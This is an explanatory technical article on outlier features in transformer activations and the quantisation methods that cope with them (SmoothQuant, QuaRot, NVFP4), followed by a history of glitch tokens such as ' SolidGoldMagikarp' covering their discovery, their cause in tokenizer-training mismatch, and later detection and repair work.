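*From Attention to Activation* tested it by changing the optimiser. It also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's averaging and division to the rotated gradient, and rotates the resulting step back. All rows below are for 130-million-parameter GPT-2 models. The modified softmax lets a head's attention weights sum to less than one.

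| Optimiser | Softmax | RMSNorm scale | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | modified | one for all | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| Adam | modified | one per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | modified | one for all | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one for all | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | standard | one for all | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | modified | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

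The model trained with SGD had no outliers and was better than the version with them, though it took much longer to train. In the earlier experiments on BERT-like models, the version without outliers was the worse model, which weakened those results. With the other two changes in place, then, whether outliers appear depends on the optimiser. But the last two rows make it hard to call Adam the only cause. With the standard softmax, or with the per-coordinate scale that Llama uses, OrthoAdam produced outliers at least as large as Adam's. Elhage and colleagues had ruled out the per-coordinate scale because removing it didn't help, but they were still training with Adam. If either Adam or the scale is enough to single out coordinates, removing one at a time will make both seem irrelevant.

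*From Attention to Activation* also concludes that outlier features and heavy attention to the first token are unrelated. Its GPT-2 results support this: OrthoAdam alone cut kurtosis on tokens after the first from 141.5 to 20.2, while the modified softmax alone left it unchanged. Its results for a Llama-style model of the same size don't show the same separation. There, OrthoAdam alone barely changed kurtosis (170.0 before, 169.5 after), and it took both changes to reach 6.9.

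*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) nearly eliminated the outliers another way, by removing the normalisation layers and compensating elsewhere in the block, without slowing training. *S2D* (2026) found large outliers in models trained with Muon, a newer optimiser that doesn't rescale each weight separately as Adam does, so Adam is probably not required for them. None of these results show what the outlier features represent. The optimiser account explains why a large feature lands on one coordinate, but not why the model has such a large feature at all.

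### Moving the outliers, and preventing them

Most engineers have to work with models that someone else has trained, so the most popular methods leave the outliers in place and change how they appear to the quantiser. *Astro* (2026) writes these methods as one equation:

$$\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W} = (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{T}^{-1})(\mathbf{T}\mathbf{W})$$

The product is the same for any invertible matrix $\mathbf{T}$, so one can choose $\mathbf{T}$ to make both factors easy to round. SmoothQuant, from 2022, uses a diagonal $\mathbf{T}$. For example, it might divide an outlier coordinate of 60 by 10 and multiply the matching weights by 10. This moves part of the rounding difficulty into the weights, which can usually tolerate it.

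Rotation methods use an orthogonal $\mathbf{T}$, which spreads an outlier over all coordinates. A suitable rotation turns (60, 0, 0, 0) into (30, 30, 30, 30), and in a vector of 4,096 entries it can spread a single 60 into entries of about 0.94 each. This works when the model's outputs don't depend on the choice of coordinates, the same freedom that puzzled Elhage and colleagues, so the model can run in coordinates that are easier to quantise. *QuaRot* (2024) builds random rotations into the weight matrices. It kept 99% of accuracy with weights, activations and stored keys and values all at 4 bits, and lost none at 6 or 8 bits with simple rounding. SpinQuant searches for a good rotation instead of using a random one, but the search takes considerable preprocessing.

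Neither approach works well on the most extreme values. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) found ordinary outlier features mainly in the inputs to the attention projections and to the first two matrices of the feed-forward block. Values above 1,000 occurred almost only in the input to the last feed-forward matrix, in the second and second-to-last layers. According to *SmoothRot* (2025), scaling alone can't handle these values, and rotation alone can make 4-bit errors worse. Spreading a value of 4,000 over 4,096 coordinates leaves about 62 in each, and rounding all of those can add more error than losing the small values would. *SmoothRot* therefore scales first and then rotates. *OffQ* (Wang, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) does the opposite of QuaRot by rotating the outliers into a single coordinate, which it then offsets, and reports better 4-bit accuracy than earlier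 methods. *CodeQuant2* (2026) still describes very low precision as a challenge, particularly for reasoning tasks.

Newer number formats limit the damage from outliers. In an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8), the steps between values grow with the size of the number. In the variant with five exponent bits and two fraction bits, the values nearest to 60 are 56 and 64, and 0.2 becomes 0.19 instead of zero. No graphics chip supported FP8 when *LLM.int8()* came out, though later ones do. Four bits leave little room for steps of different sizes. NVFP4, a format from the chip maker NVIDIA, can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, but it gives every block of 16 values its own scale. An outlier of 60 sets its block's scale to 10, which rounds every magnitude below 2.5 in that block to zero but does not harm the next block.

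Developers now want to train models in this format as well as run them, and the outliers form during training. NVIDIA published a training recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), and others have since proposed variants. *TetraJet-v2* (2025) adds explicit control of outliers and was tested on models with 70 to 370 million parameters. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several recipes on medium-sized models and leaves open whether its conclusions hold for larger production runs.

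Preventing outliers would make many of these methods unnecessary. In *From Attention to Activation*, a crude 8-bit scheme raised the perplexity of an ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 13.4 to 45.1. With OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, the model's perplexity rose only from 13.3 to 13.5. *S2D* instead corrects the weights of models already trained with Adam. Across three generations of image-and-text models, it found that outliers grew more severe with longer training. Widely used language models still have outliers. *OCGQuant* (2026) found large values in the same few coordinates across tokens in every Llama 3 and Qwen3 model it examined, with the most extreme in Qwen3. *CodeQuant* (2026) reports that outliers also occur in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks.

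## Early 2023: how glitch tokens were found

Anyone can trigger a glitch token by typing it into a chatbot, whereas seeing an outlier dimension requires inspecting a model's activations. But Rumbelow and Watkins, who made glitch tokens widely known, found them in the embeddings. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), they describe coming across the tokens at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while building a tool for something else.

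The tool searches for a prompt that makes a model as likely as possible to continue with a chosen word. Researchers do something similar with image classifiers. They start from random pixels and adjust them in small steps until the classifier assigns the highest possible probability to a label such as "goldfish". If the resulting picture shows only water, the classifier has learned to recognise the wrong thing. Tokens can't be adjusted in small steps, because the vocabulary contains nothing halfway between " cat" and " dog", so Rumbelow and Watkins adjusted embedding vectors instead and kept them close to the vectors of real tokens.

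This works only if tokens with related meanings have nearby vectors. Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, which share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with GPT-3, using k-means. This method starts with a chosen number of random centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. Most of the clusters did contain related tokens. But when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token closest to each centre, they kept getting the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". When one of these strings was the closest token to a centre, it usually didn't belong to that centre's cluster.

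Their first hypothesis was that these tokens had the smallest norm, meaning that they lay closest to the zero vector. That was wrong. Their second was that the tokens lay closest to the centroid, the average of all the embeddings:

$$\bar{\mathbf{e}} = \frac{1}{50257}\sum_{j=1}^{50257}\mathbf{e}_j$$

In GPT-J, the average token is 1.003 from the centroid and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from it.

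A token near the centroid can be the closest token to many cluster centres at once. Suppose ordinary tokens lie at distance 1 from the centroid and a cluster's centre lies at distance 0.5. With hundreds of dimensions, each member of the cluster can differ from the centre in its own direction, roughly at right angles to the line from the centroid to the centre. By Pythagoras, each member is then about 0.87 from the centre, while a token at the centroid is only 0.5 away. The same can be true of dozens of clusters, but k-means assigns the token to only one of them.

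The second hypothesis was only partly right. Distance from the centroid led Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) to glitch tokens, but it can't be used to define them. In *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they reported that the hypothesis held for GPT2-small and GPT-J but not for GPT2-xl, where the strange tokens were among the farthest from the centroid and common words such as " It" were the closest. Even in GPT2-small, four tokens from their eventual list, including "soDeliveryDate" and "inventoryQuantity", are among the 20 farthest.

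### From one reply to the whole vocabulary

They found little about the strings in a web search, so they asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Over many attempts, it reliably repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute", " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". With most of the other strings, it stopped after the opening quotation mark.

The failures depend on the token rather than the spelling. Directly after a quotation mark, "rawdownload" is a single token, and ChatGPT couldn't repeat it. After a space, the tokenizer splits the same letters into " raw" and "download", which don't cause the failure. Journalists testing ChatGPT for Vice's *ChatGPT Can Be Broken by Entering These Strange Words* found a similar contrast. ChatGPT repeated "TheNitroFan" correctly but turned "TheNitromeFan" into "182".

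ChatGPT changed from day to day and offered no control over its settings, so Rumbelow and Watkins moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They set its temperature to 0. The temperature $T$ determines how a model's scores $z_k$ for the next token become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. At a temperature of 0, the model therefore always chooses that token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

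They then put each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary into a request to repeat it, and used a program to discard every token that came back intact, ignoring differences such as capital letters. A few thousand remained. They gave these to ChatGPT in lists of 50, asked it to repeat each list exactly, and compared the replies with the originals. That left 374 tokens, about 0.7% of the vocabulary.

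They called 241 of these "merely confused". Many are fragments that rarely stand alone, and ChatGPT could easily produce them within a word but not in isolation. It repeated "bsite" as "website" and "ysics" as "physics". They called the other 133 "truly weird" because ChatGPT stalled or produced something unrelated, or GPT-3 gave an insulting, sinister or bizarre reply.

The count of 133 is approximate. Rumbelow and Watkins described their definition as fuzzy, and two tokens, " Leilan" and "aterasu", appear both among the 241 and in a later list of 141 weird ones. The filters could also have missed some tokens, since any that GPT-3 repeated correctly the first time weren't tested again. But because the test covered the whole vocabulary, its result doesn't depend on which tokens someone had already noticed. The embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J had prompted the test, but the failures occurred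 in GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

GPT-2 and GPT-J had no training in following instructions, so Rumbelow and Watkins gave them a pattern to continue. The prompt contained three strings, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a fourth string for the model to copy.

| Model | Glitch tokens copied (of 85) | English words copied (of 100) | Nonsense strings copied (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
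| GPT2-xl | 43 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

The nonsense strings are the most useful control because the models had probably never seen them either. A tokenizer splits these strings into short, familiar pieces that a model can copy one at a time, but a glitch token reaches the model as a single unfamiliar vector.

It is less clear why GPT2-xl did better than GPT-J, a much larger model. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat, but hadn't tested this. A commenter pointed out that GPT-J has separate tables for embedding and unembedding, while GPT-2 uses one table for both. This difference can't be the whole explanation, since GPT2-small also uses one table and did about as badly as GPT-J.

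### What the failures looked like

The replies from davinci-instruct-beta were more varied than ChatGPT's:

| Token | Reply | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| " guiIcon" | "idiosyncrasy" | Another word |
| "EStreamFrame" | "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." | Another glitch token |
| " strutConnector" | "C-A-T-E-R-P-O-O-L" | Spelling out a different string |
| "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." | Insult |
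| " guiActiveUn" | "You are a banana." | Non sequitur |

Many other replies were evasive, such as "I can't hear you" or a message that the user wasn't authorised. Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that about 15% of the replies contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the model can repeat without difficulty. They couldn't explain why it appeared so often.

The examples in the table are among the strangest of many thousands of replies, so they show that the model can produce insults but not how often it does. Rumbelow and Watkins tried 133 tokens in 12 wordings of the request, often several times each. One reply they published, in which the model called itself the great Dragonbound, came from a prompt with a stray quotation mark, and correcting the prompt made the result much less interesting.

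Some readers looked for a hidden meaning in the tokens. One gave a list of them to another GPT-3 model, text-davinci-003, and described the list as a coded language that something had invented to express its internal state and objectives. Asked to write a sentence in that language and translate it, the model described a powerful being that distributes its code across the universe. When the reader sent the same prompt without the tokens, the model described a sentient being striving to fulfil its purpose, so the wording of the prompt was enough to produce this kind of story. People later proposed many more such interpretations of the token " petertodd".

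The same reader had also asked the model for words associated with each token. For " SolidGoldMagikarp", it listed "Disperse", "Allocate", "Circulate" and other near-synonyms of "distribute". This suggests that the model can't output the token and that the token's vector also works like that of a different word on input. For " gmaxwell", the username of a Bitcoin developer, the model listed "Cryptocurrency" and "Blockchain". It had apparently learned something correct about that token, so at least some glitch tokens probably appeared in the training data.

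### Different replies at temperature 0

Many glitch tokens also produced different replies to the same prompt at temperature 0, where the reply should always be the same. For one prompt with " guiActiveUn", the model replied "You are not a robot" about as often as "You are a banana".

Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that rounding errors were responsible. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In the fp16 format, 2048 + 1 rounds back to 2048, so adding 1 to 2048 twice gives 2048, but adding 1 and 1 first and then 2048 gives 2050. If the order differs between runs, the model's scores can differ slightly. This affects the reply only when the top tokens have almost equal scores. The difference can then change which token scores highest, and the rest of the reply continues from a different token.

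On this account, near-ties are common after a glitch token because the model has learned no clear continuation. Rumbelow and Watkins reported no test of this idea. Rounding differences aren't specific to glitch tokens. Users of OpenAI's API had seen probabilities vary by about 1% between identical calls with ordinary prompts.

### Where the strings came from

Several of the strings were usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one post at a time and had nearly reached five million. Watkins told Vice that six of the tokens were names from the forum's top ten. The token " davidjl" is probably a shortened form of davidjl123, who had made 163,477 posts there, according to Willison (2023). A commenter who claimed to have created TPPStreamerBot said it copied a streamer's chat messages to Reddit during Twitch Plays Pokémon, a game that thousands of people controlled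 through a chat window.

Many more came from computer games. Ten tokens, including " attRot", occur in files from the spaceflight game Kerbal Space Program, and others occur in logs from Minecraft and Rocket League. " Leilan" and " Mechdragon" are from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Three Japanese tokens that form parts of the word for "thirty-one" probably come from the same game. It once had a dungeon sponsored by Baskin-Robbins, the ice cream chain known for its 31 flavours. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" appears in the page code of an online bridal shop. No one could find a source for "?????-?????-".

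Some tokens are contained in others, such as " externalTo" in " externalToEVA" and " externalToEVAOnly". The tokenizer builds long tokens by joining shorter ones, so one frequently repeated string can leave several odd tokens in the vocabulary. The searches only matched strings to places where they are common. Rumbelow and Watkins hadn't seen OpenAI's data, so they couldn't check the matches against it.

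### A partial explanation

Rumbelow and Watkins offered a possible, partial explanation based on the tokens' likely sources. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web text but trained the models on more heavily curated text. A username or a line of shop code could appear often enough in the scraped text to get its own token but hardly appear in the training text. The model would then have had almost no training on that token, which would make its output erratic. Rumbelow told Vice that this didn't fully explain how strange the output was.

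They thought a lack of training might also explain why the tokens lie near the centroid, but said they had no good argument for this. In the second post, they added that the embeddings of rarely seen tokens might stay close to their random starting values. If GPT2-xl's embeddings started out differently, that could explain why its glitch tokens are far from the centroid. They proposed examining copies of the models saved during training, but hadn't yet done so.

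EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* soon found that instruction-following models and their base models fail on these tokens in similar ways, closely enough to match several instruction-following models to their base models. The failures therefore seem to originate in the first stage of training, before a model learns to follow instructions. This is consistent with the proposed cause but doesn't establish it. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, later attributed glitch tokens to the same mismatch and introduced a way to detect them automatically.

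In December 2021, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already come close to the same explanation while exploring how much GPT-2-small's weights would reveal. The researcher tried removing every block from the model. GPT-2 uses one table for embedding and unembedding, so the score of token $v$ after token $u$ is then $\mathbf{e}_u \cdot \mathbf{e}_v$. Usually $u$ itself scores highest, but a token with a longer vector in nearly the same direction can score higher. For example, (1, 0) has a score of 1 with itself and 2 with (2, 0.1). In many such pairs, the longer vector belonged to "BuyableInstoreAndOnline".

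The researcher's best guess was that such tokens were common in the tokenizer's data but not in the model's training data. But GPT-3 responded to some of them with coherent web addresses and product details, which gave no sign that it would fail to repeat the tokens. By 2 February 2023, three days before Rumbelow and Watkins published their first post, people on Twitter were also discussing GPT-3's trouble with " SolidGoldMagikarp". They may not have discovered it independently, since Rumbelow and Watkins were already working on the tokens in January.

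On 14 February, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 models on OpenAI's developer site still gave strange replies. In June 2023, Willison noted that GPT-4 still garbled " davidjl", returning "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

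## 2023 to 2026: glitch tokens traced to the tokenizer's training data

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that OpenAI had built its vocabulary from one collection of text and trained its models on another, but they had access to neither collection. By 2024, researchers could test the idea because many organisations had released the weights of their models and a few had also released training data.

### How a token can miss out on training

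Most language models use a tokenizer built by byte-pair encoding (BPE). The method starts by splitting a sample of text into single characters or bytes, which are the first tokens. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the order it learned them.

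Suppose the sample contains "the" ten times, "xqz" six times and "hen" three times, and the vocabulary has room for four merges:

| Merge | New token | Occurrences in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| h + e | he | 13 |
| t + he | the | 10 |
| x + q | xq | 6 |
| xq + z | xqz | 6 |

If the model then trains on text that contains "the" and "hen" thousands of times but never "xqz", the token "xqz" stays in the vocabulary untrained. Rumbelow and Watkins had this mismatch in mind.

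The token "xq" has a different problem. The tokenizer always joins it with "z", so the model never sees "xq" by itself, even if its training text is full of "xqz". BPE still keeps such intermediate fragments in the vocabulary.

The StarCoder2 code models are among the few whose tokenizer training data is public. Land and Bartolo traced several of their under-trained tokens to single documents. One was a Java example that repeats a long run of Latin filler text, another contained encoded strings, and a third listed the solutions of a Wordle game by dialect, which put Swiss German words into the vocabulary. BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from, so one repetitive file can be enough to create a token.

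### Why untrained tokens end up alike

In the unembedding, training pushes all tokens that are never the right answer in nearly the same direction. The loss on a single prediction shows why. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the final hidden state, $\mathbf{w}_v$ the unembedding vector of token $v$, $p_v$ the probability that the model gives it, and $t$ the correct next token:

$$L = -\log p_t = -\mathbf{w}_t\cdot\mathbf{h} + \log\sum_l e^{\mathbf{w}_l\cdot\mathbf{h}}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{w}_v} = \big(p_v - \mathbb{1}[v=t]\big)\,\mathbf{h}$$

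The term $\mathbb{1}[v=t]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Gradient descent moves each vector against its gradient, so the correct token's vector moves towards $\mathbf{h}$ and all the others move away from it. A token that never occurs in the training text only ever moves away. With a fixed learning rate $\eta$, its total movement is

$$\Delta\mathbf{w}_v = -\eta\sum_n p_v^{(n)}\,\mathbf{h}^{(n)}$$

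where $n$ runs over all predictions. Take two predictions with hidden states (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), and let $p_v$ be 0.01 both times. The vector moves by $-\eta\,(0.02, 0)$. The part in which the hidden states differ cancels out, and the part they share adds up. Another untrained token starts with about the same tiny probability, so it moves by about the same amount. The vectors keep their random starting differences, but the shared component can grow until it outweighs them.

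Language models are usually trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent, but the argument still holds. Adam divides out the overall size of a gradient, so two vectors whose gradients differ only by a constant factor get the same updates.

At the start of training with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $p_v$ is about 1/50,000, so each push is weak. One prediction in which $v$ is the correct token pulls its vector about as far as 50,000 predictions of other tokens push it.

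On the input side, the result depends on whether the embedding and unembedding share one table. If they are separate (untied), a token that never occurs in the input gets no gradient in the embedding. Only weight decay can change its vector, by shrinking it at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, each step multiplies the vector by 0.99997, which leaves about 5% of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Without weight decay, the vector keeps its random starting value.

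If the model uses one table for both the input embedding and the unembedding (tied embeddings), training updates to a token's unembedding vector also change its input vector. Untrained tokens then have similar input vectors too, and these vectors needn't be short.

This would explain why distance from the centroid is an unreliable sign of a glitch token. The derivation predicts that untrained tokens lie close to one another in the unembedding, but not necessarily close to the average of all tokens.

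### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo turned these predictions into a search that works on any model with downloadable weights and a BPE tokenizer. They first separate three kinds of token that need different treatment. Partial UTF-8 sequences contain only some of the bytes that encode a character. The tokenizer never produces unreachable tokens from text. A program can detect one by converting the token to a string, tokenizing that string and getting a different result. Special tokens are ones that developers define by hand, such as the marker that opens a text.

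The search leaves out partial sequences and unreachable tokens because an ordinary prompt can't reliably contain them. Many of these tokens are also untrained. In Cohere's Command R models, for example, more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens were unreachable, and their weights showed no sign of training.

The next step is to rank the remaining tokens. For models with untied embeddings, Land and Bartolo use the length of the input vector, and shorter means more suspicious. For tied embeddings, they average the vectors of tokens that are known to be unused, such as placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text, and measure how far each token's vector points away from that average:

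$$\mathbf{u} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\mathbf{w}_i, \qquad C_v = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{w}_v\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}_v\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}$$

$R$ is the set of known unused tokens, and a small $C_v$ is suspicious.

The search then prompts the model with the most suspicious 2% of tokens. One prompt shows the token being copied repeatedly, another asks what it means, and a third repeats it as if the repetition would never end. The search counts a token as confirmed if the model always gives it a probability below 1% in the first three tokens of every reply. This test is strict because the model sees many correct copies of the token before it has to produce one.

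OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, has public training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare each token's weights and behaviour with how often it occurred in training. Both the length of the input vector and the measures based on the unembedding correlated strongly with the number of occurrences, over ten orders of magnitude. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens, they confirmed 191 glitch tokens. Their shortlist of 993, the top 2%, had contained 175 of these, or 92%.

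Weight decay affects the ranking as the derivation predicts. The input vectors of untrained tokens had shrunk to zero in version 1.7 of OLMo, which applies weight decay to the embeddings, but not in an earlier version that applied none. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, but it shows that vector length is a useful indicator only under some training settings, which developers don't always document.

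The prompts can also give misleading results. The marker that opens a text clearly appeared in the training data of Jamba, a model from AI21, but Jamba gave it a probability of about one in 100 million as an output. The marker occurs only at the start of the input, so Jamba was never trained to predict it. A model that always answers in English may also translate a foreign token instead of repeating it. Conversely, a token can pass the strict test and still cause errors in ordinary use.

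### The same tokenizer with different training data

Land and Bartolo confirmed under-trained tokens in all 24 models they list, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Origin of its tokenizer | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | built for GPT-2 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | built from the model's training data | 10 | 0.02% |
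| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 | 0.03% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | built for Llama | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Gemma 2B | built for Gemma | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | built for Gemma | 800 | 0.31% |

The best evidence for the mismatch comes from models that share a tokenizer. GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the Pile, the dataset used to build their vocabulary, and have very few under-trained tokens. OLMo uses the same vocabulary but was trained on other data, and it has more than ten times as many. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Pythia and OLMo are about equally large. Similarly, " SolidGoldMagikarp" passed the test in GPT-2 but failed it in GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which both use GPT-2's vocabulary.

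This is still a comparison of finished models that differ in several ways. A more direct test, which Land and Bartolo didn't run, would be to add a glitch token's string to the training data, retrain the model and check whether the token still fails. The vocabulary alone also doesn't determine the number of glitch tokens, because the smaller Gemma model has four times as many confirmed ones as the larger model.

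Differences in how programs clean up text can produce the same effect within one dataset. In GPT-2, the tab, the carriage return and nearly all other control characters appear untrained, probably because a program removed them from the training text but not from what users type. The model Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently", apparently because the code for a line break, "\n", was misread as a letter.

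Land and Bartolo couldn't use weights to rank the tokens of models available only through an API. Instead, they guessed candidate glitch tokens from the vocabulary and asked each model to reformat a list of supposed passwords without changing them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o garbled many of the strings, then couldn't distinguish their wrong copies from the originals. Some candidates from the tokenizer for Anthropic's Claude 2 caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models, which apparently use another tokenizer.

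### Fragments inside longer tokens

Rumbelow and Watkins had been puzzled to find " practition" on their list, since it is part of an ordinary word. The forum post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* counted how often such tokens occur in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data:

| Token | Occurrences | Longer tokens that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| " practition" | 13 | " practitioner" (9,942), " practitioners" (14,646) |
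| "ortunately" | 14 | "fortunately" (4,329), " fortunately" (10,768), "Fortunately" (15,667) |
| " volunte" | 34 | " volunteer" (20,037), " volunteers" (20,284) and others |

The 13 occurrences of " practition" come mostly from misspellings, broken lines and the rare word "practitioning". Elsewhere, the tokenizer merged the fragment into one of the longer tokens. The first two fragments behaved like glitch tokens in GPT-2, but " volunte" didn't. This suggests that a few dozen occurrences may be enough for a token to behave normally, although three tokens are too few to establish a threshold.

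Fragments don't depend on a mismatch between datasets, so they occur even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. Land and Bartolo give "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav" as examples from GPT-NeoX and Pythia, where this is the case.

BPE numbers its tokens in the order it creates them, and *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* uses this to find fragments without access to the training data. " TheNitrome" is number 42,089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42,090. The second merge came immediately after the first, which suggests that the shorter string hardly ever occurred outside the longer one. This method misses some fragments, such as " practition", which is number 17,629, thousands of places ahead of both longer forms, probably because its count combined the occurrences of both.

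Some newer tokenizers avoid leaving such tokens behind. According to *MUTANT* (Rana, Menezes and colleagues, 2025), the BPE variant PickyBPE discards merges that add little, and another variant, Scaffold-BPE, removes rare intermediate tokens. The paper also compares two tokenizers for Indian languages, built from the same data and with the same first 90% of their vocabulary. One filled the last 10% with ordinary word pieces, and the other with frequent phrases such as "in the morning".

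Rana and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters on each tokenizer. Both vocabularies included a few dummy tokens that never occurred in the text. In the model whose vocabulary included phrases, far fewer other tokens had vectors close to those of the dummies. Unlike the comparison of finished models, this experiment made a controlled change to the vocabulary. But they identified the tokens only by their vectors, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have failed a repetition test.

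### Replication in newer models

In January 2025, *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* searched the vocabulary of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for glitch tokens. It removed tokens with non-standard characters, which cut the list from 128,000 to 70,698, and then asked DeepSeek-V3 twice, in slightly different words, to repeat each remaining token. Many of the tokens the model failed to repeat were fragments. It turned "CHANTABILITY" into "MERCHANTABILITY" and "reeNode" into "TreeNode". Others came from Cebuano and other Philippine languages.

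The survey confirms that glitch tokens occur in a model with a different vocabulary, but it doesn't show how common they are, because the author sorted the failures by hand and gave no total. As a commenter pointed out, the filter probably removed many usable tokens, since most of the strings that look broken decode to normal text. The quotation marks in the prompts also hid some glitch tokens by changing how the tokenizer split the text.

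OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 with a new vocabulary. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* reported that more than 90 of its 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam websites and advertised things like pornography and lotteries. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) classed over 23% of the tokens with more than two Chinese characters as pornography or online gambling. It found similar tokens in many of the 23 other models it examined, but GPT's vocabulary had the worst pollution.

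Language Log also claims that such phrases make up 90% of the language used to train the model. That doesn't follow, because the longest tokens are a poor sample of the text. A long phrase becomes a token only if it recurs word for word, which happens far more in spam than in other writing.

The vocabulary is also better evidence of the tokenizer's training data than of the model's. *Problematic Tokens* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes GPT-4o's trouble with Chinese to a vocabulary built separately from the training data. Embarrassing tokens are not necessarily glitch tokens, because the spam tokens would be under-trained if OpenAI removed the spam before training the model, but well trained if it didn't. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) makes this distinction for Qwen2.5, where clusters of objectionable tokens leave such a strong trace in the unembedding that they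 appear to have been over-represented in training.

Other researchers have tried to detect glitch tokens without assuming what their vectors look like. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, look for tokens that leave the model uncertain when it has to repeat them. They measure this by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations seem about equally likely:

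$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

Computing $H$ for every token would take as long as testing them all. *GlitchMiner* therefore computes $H$ for one token, uses the gradient to estimate $H$ for the 32 tokens nearest to it in embedding space, and tests the eight with the highest estimates. It then continues from the one with the highest actual entropy. A token counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts.

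Across ten models from five families, the first 1,000 tokens that *GlitchMiner* selected contained 612 glitch tokens on average. This was a modest improvement of about 10% over the best earlier method in a comparison that included Land and Bartolo's search. Searching for high entropy can also miss glitch tokens, because a model that confidently mistakes a token for another word has low entropy.

### Repair as a test of the cause

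In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked whether glitch tokens can be fixed without changing the model. The obvious way is to delete the merge that produces the token, so that the tokenizer stops one step earlier. In Llama-3.1-8B, this repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, which increased the total number of failures. Normal tokens break because many glitch tokens are fragments the tokenizer needs to build them. Without "rastructure", for instance, the tokenizer for Qwen3.8 splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces.

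*GlitchPatch* replaces glitch tokens after the tokenizer has split the text, without changing the tokenizer itself. For each glitch token, it searches the vocabulary for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string, tries the most promising ones in several prompts and saves the best. Across ten models, this repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens on tests with different wording. It can't affect normal tokens, because it never replaces them.

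Tang and colleagues compared this with three methods that intervene inside the model:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | activations in later layers | 24.63% |
| GlitchEdit | the token's embedding vector | 58.39% |
| GlitchCleaner | adds a small trained module | 70.73% |
| GlitchPatch | the tokens the model receives | 85.10% |

They ran the comparison themselves, so the ranking deserves some caution. The two repairs at the input are also good evidence about the cause. GlitchPatch keeps the text and every weight the same and changes only which vectors represent the string. GlitchEdit mixes the token's vector with those of normal neighbours. Both often fix the failure, so in those cases the fault lies in the token's vector, not in the string or the rest of the model. These repairs don't prove that too little training made the vector bad. The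 best evidence for that is still the comparison with OLMo's training data.

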